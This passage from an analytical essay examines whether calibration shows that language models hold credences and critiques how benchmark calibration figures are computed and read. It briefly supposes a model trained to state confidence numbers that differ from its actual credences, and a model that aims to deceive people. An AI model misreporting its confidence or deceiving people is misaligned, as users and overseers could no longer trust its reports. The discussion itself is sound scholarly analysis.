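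Σ_k q_k ℓ(k, a) and Σ_k f_k ℓ(k, a).

These are equal for every loss function only if f_k = q_k for every class.

Van Fraassen gives another reason to test all the probabilities together. He asks when a set of judgements could be calibrated in some imaginary series of days. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to rain and 0.6 to no rain on every day in the series. The shares of wet and dry days add up to 1, but the forecasts add up to 1.3, so at least one forecast is off by 0.15 or more. If the forecasts are 0.7 and 0.3, both are correct when seven days out of ten are wet. Van Fraassen proves that judgements can come arbitrarily close to calibration in such a series if and only if they obey the laws of probability. The proof compares days on which the forecaster gives the same answer to every question, not just to one.

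The first objection to this argument is that nobody can verify full-distribution calibration when there are many classes. Gopalan and colleagues prove this by comparing two situations. In the first, a calibrated model spreads its predictions evenly over many probability vectors that are all far apart, for example a trillion of them. In the second, the model makes the same predictions, but each vector is always followed by the same class, drawn in advance from that vector's probabilities. The model is now badly miscalibrated, but the two situations look the same until a vector comes up twice. With a trillion vectors, this takes about a million cases, and the number of such vectors can grow exponentially with the number of classes. A model's distance from the nearest calibrated model is a more forgiving measure, but the same argument applies to it.

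An attribution of credence could require a condition that nobody can check, but then nobody could use that condition as evidence for the attribution. When there are many classes, researchers can at most report that they looked for departures from full-distribution calibration in several ways and found none.

We also don't require calibration before attributing credences to people. We can say that Amy is half confident about her package without checking what happened on every other day when she had the same credences about delivery, loss and delay. One reply is that we have other evidence about Amy. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that language models lack the shared evolutionary and cultural history that normally helps people interpret one another. This could justify asking for more evidence from a model. But if calibration only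 makes up for missing evidence, other evidence could replace it, so the attribution doesn't strictly require calibration.

Even full-distribution calibration leaves part of a credence function untested. We can use the model's vector to calculate a credence in disease 1 conditional on disease 3 being ruled out, but the model might not give the same number if we told it that disease 3 was ruled out.

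Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, tested how models respond to new evidence. They trained small language models on an artificial language that can only express the order of 200 items, and devised a procedure for extracting degrees of belief from them. After the initial training, these degrees of belief were incoherent, even though the training texts were consistent. Further training on texts the models had written made their degrees of belief more coherent and enabled the models to adjust related beliefs after new evidence, roughly as probability theory prescribes. Betz and Richardson conclude, without appealing to calibration, that such models hold degrees of belief.

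### The decisions at issue

Zhao and colleagues propose decision calibration, a condition between these extremes. The argument for using it to attribute credences is that if a credence's role is to help someone choose an action and predict its consequences, it should be enough for the predicted losses to match the actual losses in the decisions at issue.

Let p(X) be the model's vector, and let δ be a decision rule, which selects an action for every vector. For a given collection of loss functions, the model has decision calibration if

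E Σ_k p_k(X) ℓ(k, δ(p(X))) = E ℓ(Y, δ(p(X)))

for every loss function ℓ in the collection and every rule δ that is the best one, according to the model's probabilities, for some loss function in the collection with the same actions. The left side is the average loss that a decision-maker expects from the model's probabilities, and the right side is the average loss that they actually suffer.

For example, a model might sort skin lesions into melanoma, other cancers and harmless lesions, and two hospitals might use its predictions to decide whom to treat. At both hospitals, an untreated cancer costs 10 points. A needless treatment costs 2 points at North Hospital and 10 at South Hospital. North Hospital should therefore treat patients whose probability of cancer is above 1/6, and South Hospital those above 1/2. Here are three equally common predictions, with the expected and actual losses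 per patient:

| Prediction | Actual frequencies | North: action | North: expected, actual | South: action | South: expected, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | treat | 0.8, 0.6 | treat | 4, 3 |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | treat | 1.2, 1.4 | don't treat | 4, 3 |
| (0.0, 0.1, 0.9) | (0.0, 0.1, 0.9) | don't treat | 1, 1 | don't treat | 1, 1 |
| average | | | 1, 1 | | 3, 2.33 |

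The model has decision calibration for North Hospital's loss function, even though two of its three predictions are wrong. North Hospital treats both groups, so the errors cancel. South Hospital treats only one of these groups, and its expected loss is too high.

North Hospital could replace both wrong predictions with their average, (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), without changing any of its decisions. This average exactly matches the frequencies among those patients, so the simplified model has full-distribution calibration. More generally, Zhao and colleagues prove that if a model has decision calibration for all loss functions with K actions, then for each such loss function there is a simplified model that makes at most K different predictions, has full-distribution calibration and leads to the same decisions.

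Decision calibration also guarantees that a hospital has no reason to switch to another rule from the collection. Under the model's probabilities, no rule has a lower expected loss than the hospital's own. If expected and actual losses agree for every rule, none has a lower actual loss either.

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on skin lesion images in seven categories, using a network that was about 90 percent accurate. When they simulated a hospital choosing whether to treat, the hospital usually lost much more than the network's probabilities implied. After they recalibrated the network for decisions, the expected and actual losses almost matched. On ImageNet, the method still helped with 1,000 classes, though less than with ten.

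The number of test cases needed to check decision calibration grows only polynomially with the numbers of classes and actions, which is a great advantage over full-distribution calibration. But Gopalan and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can perform the check in polynomial time, even with only two actions. Zhao and colleagues use an approximate search instead.

Decision calibration has two problems as an account of credence. First, it depends on who uses the model's probabilities, and a credence does not. The same model has decision calibration for North Hospital but not for South Hospital, yet its credence that a patient has melanoma, if it has one, must be the same for both. Second, the hospitals make the decisions. Amy's credence guides what Amy does, but the definition does not require the model's probabilities to guide anything the model does.

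A defender could apply the condition to the model's own decisions, such as whether to answer a question, look something up or say "I don't know". This would restore the link between credence and action, but researchers would first have to show that the probabilities guide those decisions.

### Credences without calibration

The last argument is that attributing a credence doesn't require calibration of any kind:

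1. An overconfident person has credences that don't match the frequencies.
2. A barometer can match the frequencies, if its dial shows how often rain has followed each reading, but it has no credences.
3. So calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for having credences. It measures how accurate credences are, if there are any.

Van Fraassen distinguishes whether a judgement is reasonable, which we can ask when someone makes it, from whether later events vindicate it. He treats calibration as a form of vindication. On this view, calibration presupposes a judgement and can't show that there is one.

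Research on coherent forecasters supports the same conclusion. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane imagines a person who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. These credences are coherent, so by Dawid's theorem the person must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. They will probably turn out to be wrong within days, but that won't show that they lacked credences.

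Dawid asked whether anyone with coherent credences could take their track record into account so well that they could never turn out to be miscalibrated. Oakes (1985) proved that no one can. *The calibration question (1984)* instead redefines calibration as a property of a person's entire body of opinion, so that all coherent opinions are well calibrated. But Kadane's imaginary person would then count as well calibrated too, so we could not use calibration in this sense to tell whether someone's forecasts are any good.

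Forecasters who want a good calibration record can even have a reason to announce numbers that are not their credences. Dawid mentions forecasters who "cheat" in this way. Suppose it has rained on four of the ten days for which a forecaster announced a 50 percent chance of rain, and the forecaster is now 90 percent confident that it will rain tomorrow. Announcing 50 percent again will probably improve the record, from four out of ten to five out of eleven. Training a model for good calibration could similarly reward it for stating numbers that differ from its credences, if it has any.

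The main objection to this argument comes from the principle of charity, which holds that we can't interpret someone as having beliefs if those beliefs are mostly false. According to Donald Davidson, an interpreter has to start by assuming that a speaker mostly believes truths. Herrmann and Levinstein apply a similar principle to language models, but they require accuracy only on questions a model should be able to answer. A model could meet this requirement by being nearly certain of obvious truths and still be badly overconfident about difficult questions. Conversely, a constant score can be calibrated but gives an interpreter no basis for attributing beliefs.

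### Recalibrating a score without changing the model

Suppose a model's answers with a score of 0.7 are right half the time, and those with a score of 0.9 are right 75 percent of the time. The model looks overconfident. A researcher writes a table that converts 0.7 to 0.5, 0.9 to 0.75, and every other score to the fraction of answers with that score that are right. The new scores are perfectly calibrated, but the model's weights, internal states and answers have not changed. If calibration made a score a credence, the researcher would have given the model credences by writing a conversion table.

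Almost any score can be calibrated by replacing each value with the actual accuracy of the answers that received it. If accuracy rises with the original score, this conversion also keeps the answers in the same order.

The original score doesn't have to be related to confidence. Suppose a model's answers are right 80 percent of the time if they have fewer than ten words and 50 percent of the time otherwise. Converting "short" to 0.8 and "long" to 0.5 gives a calibrated score, but nobody would call the length of an answer a degree of belief. The length of the question might also work, which would give a calibrated score before the model had read anything.

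We can therefore use calibration to decide which number to assign to a state of the model, but not whether the state is a credence. Dawid makes a related distinction between a person and a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis. Users can modify or discard a miscalibrated system without difficulty, since they never regarded it as infallible. But coherent forecasters who know their record can't consistently recalibrate their own forecasts. If they already took the record into account in forecasting 30 percent, they can't also hold that the record makes the probability 20 percent.

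This suggests that the converted score could be our credence rather than the model's. If a forecaster's 30 percent forecasts of rain come true 20 percent of the time, a listener may do well to have a credence of 20 percent in rain, though the forecaster's own credence may still be 30 percent. Likewise, 0.75 could be the credence we should have after seeing the model's 0.9.

The recalibration argument is weaker for a set of related probabilities, because most conversions make them incoherent. Suppose an image classifier gives 0.5 to "cat" and 0.25 each to "dog" and "toad". Temperature scaling with T = 0.5 squares these numbers and divides them by their sum, which gives about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. If we ask only whether the picture shows a cat, the classifier gives 0.5 to "yes" and 0.5 to "no", and the same scaling leaves both unchanged. The probability of a cat would then be 0.67 or 0.5, depending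 on the question.

If an increasing function converts each probability separately and the results always add up correctly, it can't change any of them. It has to convert 1 to 1, so it must convert each of two equal halves to 1/2, each of three equal parts to 1/3, and so on. So if a model's probabilities are coherent over enough related propositions, no such function can convert them into different coherent probabilities. Any mismatch with the frequencies is then a real error, not just an unfamiliar scale. But this doesn't tell us whether the model has credences, because coherent numbers are not necessarily credences.

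### What the model does with the number

The best reply to the recalibration argument is that the model's own use of a score fixes its scale. Take two models with the same scores and the same accuracy as in the example, so that in both of them a score of 0.7 goes with an accuracy of 50 percent and a score of 0.9 with an accuracy of 75 percent. Both can say "I don't know" instead of answering, and a wrong answer costs 1 point. Researchers vary the cost of "I don't know" and record the lowest score at which each model answers:

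| Cost of "I don't know" | Credence needed to answer | Model A answers from | Model B answers from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

Models A and B are each right on 75 percent of the answers they score at 0.9. Model A acts on that score as a credence of 0.9, so it is overconfident. Model B acts on it as someone should act on a credence of 0.75, so its credence is 0.75, which is accurate. The conversion table, which maps 0.9 to 0.75, gives Model B's credence correctly but hides Model A's overconfidence. A calibration test that uses only the scores and whether the answers are right can't distinguish the two models.

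So the reply is right that a score can have a definite scale, but we learn what that scale is from the model's behaviour. Once we know the scale, we can use calibration to test whether the credences are accurate.

A model's behaviour also depends on its aims. A model that treats its scores as probabilities of being right, but treats a wrong answer as 2.5 times as bad as the researchers intended, would also answer only when its score is at least 0.9 if the penalty for "I don't know" is 0.25. If that penalty is 0.5, however, this model would answer from 0.8, whereas Model B answers from 0.7. Varying the penalties can thus help to separate caution from a different scale, though a more complicated pattern of caution could still produce the same behaviour as a different scale. Herrmann and Levinstein note that the aims of language models are unclear. A model that aims to deceive people benefits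 from true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but it will say different things.

### Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model for a representation of how likely statements are to be true. They propose four criteria, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: where we expect the model to know the answer, its beliefs should mostly be true. If it has credences, they should do well on a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Under such a rule, people can expect the best result only if they report their actual credences.
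- Coherence: the credences should obey the laws of probability, extend to combinations of statements and stay the same when someone rephrases a statement.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the representation should work across different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation when it produces its output.

Calibration appears only in a footnote, as a possible addition to the four. It would test claims the model could not know, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even.

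Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a probe's accuracy alone is not enough to attribute beliefs to a model, because other properties often coincide with truth in a set of test statements. Earlier probes had seemed to read a model's beliefs with high accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. Coherence alone is not enough either, because a probe might have found a representation of what most Westerners believe, which can be about as coherent as a representation of what is true.

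Researchers can test whether the model uses the representation by changing it and seeing what the model does. Suppose they alter it so that the model treats "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, it was probably relying on the representation.

Uniformity limits how freely researchers can recalibrate. Suppose that answers scored 0.9 are correct 75 percent of the time in medicine and 60 percent of the time in history. A separate conversion table for each subject would make both sets of scores calibrated. But if a score of 0.9 has to represent the same credence in both subjects, that credence must be miscalibrated in at least one of them. Without this limit, researchers could explain away any miscalibration as a difference in scale.

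Herrmann and Levinstein examine models' internal states partly because they considered language models' behaviour too limited to reveal stable beliefs. This reason has weakened since 2024. Smolin and Wilder, for example, found that one hidden number per case could predict many of a capable model's answers and decisions. Evidence from choices and from internal states can now complement each other.

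### Three claims in one attribution

Keeling and Street ask separately whether language models have credences and whether the usual readouts track them. Whether the credences are accurate is a third question. To say that a model has a well-calibrated credence of 0.7 is therefore to make three claims: that the model has credences, that 0.7 is the value of one of them, and that this credence is accurate.

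No calibration condition establishes that a model has credences. Discrimination is more relevant, because converting the scores with a table that preserves their order does not change it. Good discrimination shows that a score contains information about which answers are right. But the length of an answer can contain such information too, so attributing credences also requires evidence that the model uses the score and that its scores are coherent.

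Keeling and Street consider whether credences are the best explanation of what language models can do, and find the evidence inconclusive. Probes can predict from a model's internal states whether statements are true, but they could also do this if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth. And even if the states are beliefs, they may not come in degrees. Calibration on all of a model's answers taken together has some bearing on whether the model has credences, because it implies coherence. But researchers can test coherence directly, without knowing any of the right answers.

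The claim that the number reports a credence concerns the readout. Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time when it states a confidence of 70 percent, but its token probabilities for the same answers are around 90 percent. Its credence may be 0.7, as it states, or it may be 0.9 and the model has learned to state better-calibrated numbers than the ones it acts on. The stated percentage is better calibrated in both cases, so researchers need to find out which number fits the model's choices, as with Model A and Model B.

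For many practical purposes, it does not matter whether a calibrated signal reflects a credence. Keeling and Street point out that such a signal is enough to help users decide how far to trust a model's statements. The distinction matters to researchers who want models to be honest about their internal states.

Calibration bears directly only on the claim that the credence is accurate, and the right condition depends on what the researcher attributes:

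| Attribution | Condition that tests its accuracy |
|---|---|
| confidence that the model's answer is right, whatever the answer is | confidence calibration |
| a credence in the answer given, such as disease 1 | top-label calibration |
| a credence in a particular class, whether or not it is the top answer | calibration of that class |
| credences in all the classes, and the conditional credences they imply | full-distribution calibration |
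| probabilities that are good enough for certain decisions | decision calibration for those decisions |

All of these conditions concern averages. Zhao and colleagues warn that a hospital can rely on decision calibration for its patients as a group but can't promise any one patient a low expected loss. Likewise, a calibrated model's probability of 0.7 for Canberra may be far too low if the model gets nearly every other capital right.

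## What commonly reported figures test

Most published calibration figures for language models use one number per question, the model's confidence in the answer it gave. Such a figure tests confidence calibration at best. Its strength as evidence about credences also depends on the readout, the set of possible answers and how researchers estimated the error.

### Expected calibration error on multiple-choice tests

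The most familiar figure is the binned ECE for the option the model chooses. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) uses it to test whether rewarding a model for agreeing with wrong answers worsens its calibration. Sahoo tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects from the MMLU dataset. He converted the model's raw scores for the letters A to D into four probabilities that add up to 1, took the highest as the confidence, and sorted the answers into 11 bins of equal size.

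The ECE was 0.097 before the training, with a 95 percent interval from 0.075 to 0.126, and 0.103 afterwards. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), so the data do not show the "collapse" in the title. But the model was miscalibrated both before and after the training, since with about 91 answers per bin, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of at most about 0.04.

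These figures support only the claim that the probability of the chosen letter is inaccurate as a confidence in the answer. They don't test the probabilities of the other three options, and they can hide a preference for certain letters. Sahoo also recalibrated the model with a method that can adjust each letter separately. On 800 questions, this lowered the original model's ECE from 0.101 to 0.060 and raised its accuracy from 55.0 to 56.5 percent. The letters have no fixed meaning across questions, so if the 12 extra correct answers are not due to chance, the method must have corrected a bias toward some letters or exploited an uneven answer key.

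### Pooling all the options

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues treated the probability of each answer option as a separate forecast. They found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) did the same with MMLU questions. The ECE was 0.007 for the model trained only on text and 0.074 after further training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that rewards the kinds of answers people prefer.

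A pooled error can be much smaller than the error for the top answer. Suppose a model gives its favourite option 0.7 and each of the other three 0.1 on 100 questions, and its favourite is right 60 times. The confidence error is 0.1. Pooling gives 100 forecasts of 0.7, of which 60 percent come true, and 300 forecasts of 0.1, of which 40, or 13.3 percent, come true. The pooled error is

0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.033 = 0.05.

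So GPT-4's 0.074 is not comparable with Sahoo's 0.097. If GPT-4's errors had the pattern in this example, its error for the top answer would be about 0.15.

Later studies mostly confirm that such training harms calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) trace part of the problem to the chat format, in which models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. But the effect may depend on the measure. Matta and colleagues report that RLHF improved models' scores on their measures of usefulness, which cover calibration and discrimination, without making the models' probabilities coherent.

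### How Humanity's Last Exam measures calibration

The best-known leaderboard with a calibration figure is the one for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in over a hundred subjects. About a quarter are multiple-choice and the rest need a short answer. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard gives each model's accuracy with a margin of error. For most models it also gives a calibration error, but with no margin of error. In November 2026 the leading model had an accuracy of 54.8 ± 1.9 percent and a calibration error of 39 percent.

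The choice of questions affects how well calibrated a model appears. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes a short-answer question only if every model it was tried on, including GPT-4o and o1, got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. This filters out most of the questions those models answered correctly, so even a perfectly calibrated model among them would look overconfident. GPT-4o's calibration error of 89 percent is therefore partly a result of the selection. The test is fairer to newer models, whose answers were not used to select the questions, but questions that misled older models may mislead newer ones too.

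The instructions ask the tested model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 percent, in that order. A second model, o3-mini, then compares the answer with the answer key and extracts the confidence. It is instructed to enter 100 if the tested model gave no confidence. A model that declines to answer and gives no percentage is therefore scored as wrong with 100 percent confidence.

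The effect can be large because of the formula, a root-mean-square (RMS) error:

RMS error = √( Σ_m (n_m / n) × (acc_m − conf_m)² ).

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on 90 percent of the questions and declines the rest without giving a percentage. The refusals have a gap of 1, so the RMS error is √0.1, or about 32 percent. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 200 four-option questions, instead replaces each refusal with a random option and a confidence of 25 percent. These guesses are right a quarter of the time, so on average they add nothing to the calibration error.

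Scale Labs calculates the formula using an existing program's default settings. *AugMix* (2019), an earlier paper that uses the same measure, sorts predictions by confidence and puts 100 in each bin, which would make 25 bins here. With bins of that size, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average RMS error of at most about 5 percent by chance, so an error of 39 percent is far too large for chance to explain.

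Others have used the measure with different bins. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, has 398 tasks and uses bins of 40, for which the corresponding limit is 8 percent. *AssertBench* (2025) uses bins of 50, and Matta and colleagues use 20 bins of equal width.

The published errors also seem slightly too low. With any choice of bins, the RMS error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives both numbers for several models on the exam. For o1, average confidence is 93 percent and accuracy is 8.0 percent, so the error must be at least about 85, but the reported error is 83. For o4-mini it must be at least about 59, and the reported error is 57. Perhaps the program leaves some answers out. Omitting one of 25 bins would lower the error by about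 this much.

### Reading the leaderboard

The third-place model had an accuracy of 46.4 percent and a calibration error of 51. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* identifies it as Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If Gemini had reported 100 percent confidence in every answer, its error would have been 53.6, so it probably reported very high confidence in nearly all of them.

This is good evidence that the stated percentages were far too high on these questions. If the percentages report the model's credence that its answer is right, that credence is inaccurate. But the calibration error cannot show whether they report that credence, and it provides no information about the answers the model did not give.

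The answer key adds some uncertainty. Using a sample of 200 questions, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the answers. Not every disagreement means that the key is wrong. If a tenth of the key's answers were wrong, a model that knew every correct answer and always stated 100 percent confidence would still have a calibration error. That error would be about 32 percent if all the affected answers fell into bins of their own, and 10 percent if they were spread evenly across the bins.

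Calibration errors can fall even if models haven't become better at judging their answers. GPT-4o answered 2.7 percent of the questions correctly in 2025. A model that always stated 95 percent confidence would have a calibration error of about 92 at that accuracy and about 40 at the current leader's accuracy.

Accuracy can't explain every difference, though. The model in second place was right about as often as Gemini, 46.5 percent of the time, but its calibration error was only 20, so its stated confidence must have been much closer to its accuracy. This doesn't show that the model was more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, since stating 66.5 percent every time would also give an error of 20.

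Han and colleagues examined this problem after OpenAI's o3 had a calibration error of 34, far below its predecessors. When they replaced its percentages with random numbers between 0 and 100, they reported an error of 36, though the published formula would give about 41. Their reliability diagram showed no clear relation between o3's confidence and its accuracy. Because o3 was right only 20 percent of the time, lower percentages were enough to reduce the error. Random numbers between 0 and 40 would have given about 12.

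Phan and colleagues interpret high calibration errors as a sign that a model hallucinates, or invents answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model could invent every answer, state 0 percent confidence each time and have no calibration error.

### Easy tests and constant confidence

On an easy test, constant high confidence produces a low calibration error. If a model always states 100 percent, its error equals its share of wrong answers. Han and colleagues found that o1 had an average confidence of 100 percent on GSM8K, a set of simpler mathematics problems, with an accuracy of 96.4 percent and a calibration error of 4. On Humanity's Last Exam, its average confidence was only slightly lower, at 93 percent, but its error was 83, mostly because the questions were harder.

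Recalibration can also produce a low calibration error on harder tests. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports this for Jais, one of two language models in the study. Temperature scaling moved the model's confidence on almost every question close to its overall accuracy. The ECE became small, but the AUROC was between 0.579 and 0.600, little better than chance.

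### Why figures from different readouts are not comparable

Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, compared two confidence readouts from Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims. The ECE was 23.5 percent for stated confidence and 12.9 percent for a score that combines token probabilities with the consistency of the model's explanations. Since both figures come from the same model, a table that reported 23.5 percent for one model and 12.9 percent for another could show a difference due entirely to the readouts.

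The combined score isn't on the scale of a probability. One of its two parts is usually the difference between the probabilities of "true" and "false". If a model gives them 0.75 and 0.25, this part is 0.5, although a calibrated model with those probabilities would be right 75 percent of the time. The score may be useful for deciding when to look something up, but a low ECE doesn't make it a credence in the claim.

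Small changes to a single readout can also change measured calibration. When Han and colleagues asked o3 to explain its confidence as well as its answer, its calibration error on GSM8K fell from 24 to 9 percent, while its accuracy hardly changed. If o3 has credences about its answers, at least one version of the question measured them badly.

The proposition that a model's confidence is about can depend on when the model is asked. Humanity's Last Exam asks for confidence after the model has answered, so the number concerns a particular answer. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of computer tasks, asks for the probability of success before the model starts and averages five estimates per task. That average concerns the model's ability, including the chance of a technical failure, because attempts that end in an error count as failures.

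### Brier scores, log loss and AUROC

ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank 15 models by their Brier scores, which combine calibration with discrimination and accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and was right 82.7 percent of the time. A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105 with an accuracy of 70.5 percent.

These scores are almost equal, but for different reasons. Always stating the overall accuracy as the confidence would score 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143 on Gemini's answers and 0.705 × 0.295 = 0.208 on the volunteer's. Gemini's percentages improved on this by 0.040 and the volunteer's by 0.103. So unless Gemini was badly miscalibrated, the volunteer was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Gemini made up for it by answering more questions correctly.

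Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, has the same ambiguity. It also becomes infinite if a model states 100 percent confidence in a single wrong answer, so it is awkward for models that often state 100 percent.

Reporting several figures together helps, which is why *CALIBER* (2026) gives ECE, Brier score and AUROC. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) also report several figures in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, but for a much harder task. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They excluded 13 as unsuitable. For the remaining 87, the model's average probability was 61.7 percent, and it settled nine, or 10.3 percent.

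The ECE was 0.513, almost exactly the difference between these percentages, because the model was overconfident in every bin. The Brier score was 0.351, whereas a constant forecast of 10.3 percent would have scored 0.093. The AUROC was 0.714, which suggests that the forecasts partly distinguished the problems the model could solve from those it couldn't. The evidence for overconfidence is strong, but the evidence for discrimination is weak, because the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.1 with only nine successes, and several of those used the same argument. Unlike Humanity's Last Exam, this test selected problems by the model's forecasts and not by its failures, so a calibrated model could have passed.

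### Should every benchmark report calibration?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argued in September 2026 that every benchmark result should come with a calibration score. They checked public reports on nine models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. They point out that the usual measures need only a confidence score and a correctness judgment for each item, which most benchmarks could already supply. EvalScope, a program for running benchmarks, prompts models for a confidence score with each answer to Humanity's Last Exam but lists accuracy as the only metric.

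Their proposal would make overconfidence much easier to notice, and they rightly ask researchers to state which readout they tested. But in their main example, they compare two models that are right 90 percent of the time and prefer the one whose confidence is lower when it is wrong. A leaderboard couldn't identify that model by calibration alone, because a model that always states 90 percent is perfectly calibrated even though its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. The leaderboard would need a measure of discrimination such as the AUROC, which they consider less useful.

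One score and one judgment per question are enough to test only the model's top answer. If each option counted as a separate item, a four-option question would supply four scores and four judgments, enough to check the options the model did not choose as well. If the records also showed which options belong to the same question, researchers could reconstruct the whole set of probabilities and apply calibration lenses to it. Recording each question's subject would let them check for errors in opposite directions, such as in medicine and history. Also asking the model about negations would allow tests of coherence without further judgments of correctness. Benchmarks could therefore support many more tests by publishing these records instead of only a calibration score.

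### What each figure can support

The claims in the third column all presuppose other evidence that the number reports a credence.

| Reported figure | What it tests | Claim about credences it can support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| binned ECE of the chosen option | confidence calibration of token probabilities | confidence in the chosen answers is accurate on average | other options, discrimination, the value expected by chance |
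| ECE pooled over all options | calibration of the options, taken one at a time and pooled | credences in single options are accurate on average | errors that cancel between subjects, conditional credences |
| RMS error of stated confidence | confidence calibration of stated percentages | stated confidence in the answers given is accurate on average | other answers, discrimination, whether the model acts on the percentage |
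| average confidence minus accuracy | whether the overall average is right | the model is overconfident or underconfident overall | errors that cancel between high and low scores |
| Brier score or log loss | calibration and discrimination together | one set of credences is more accurate than another on the same propositions | how much of the score is due to calibration |
| AUROC | discrimination only | higher credences tend to go with right answers | whether the numbers match the frequencies |
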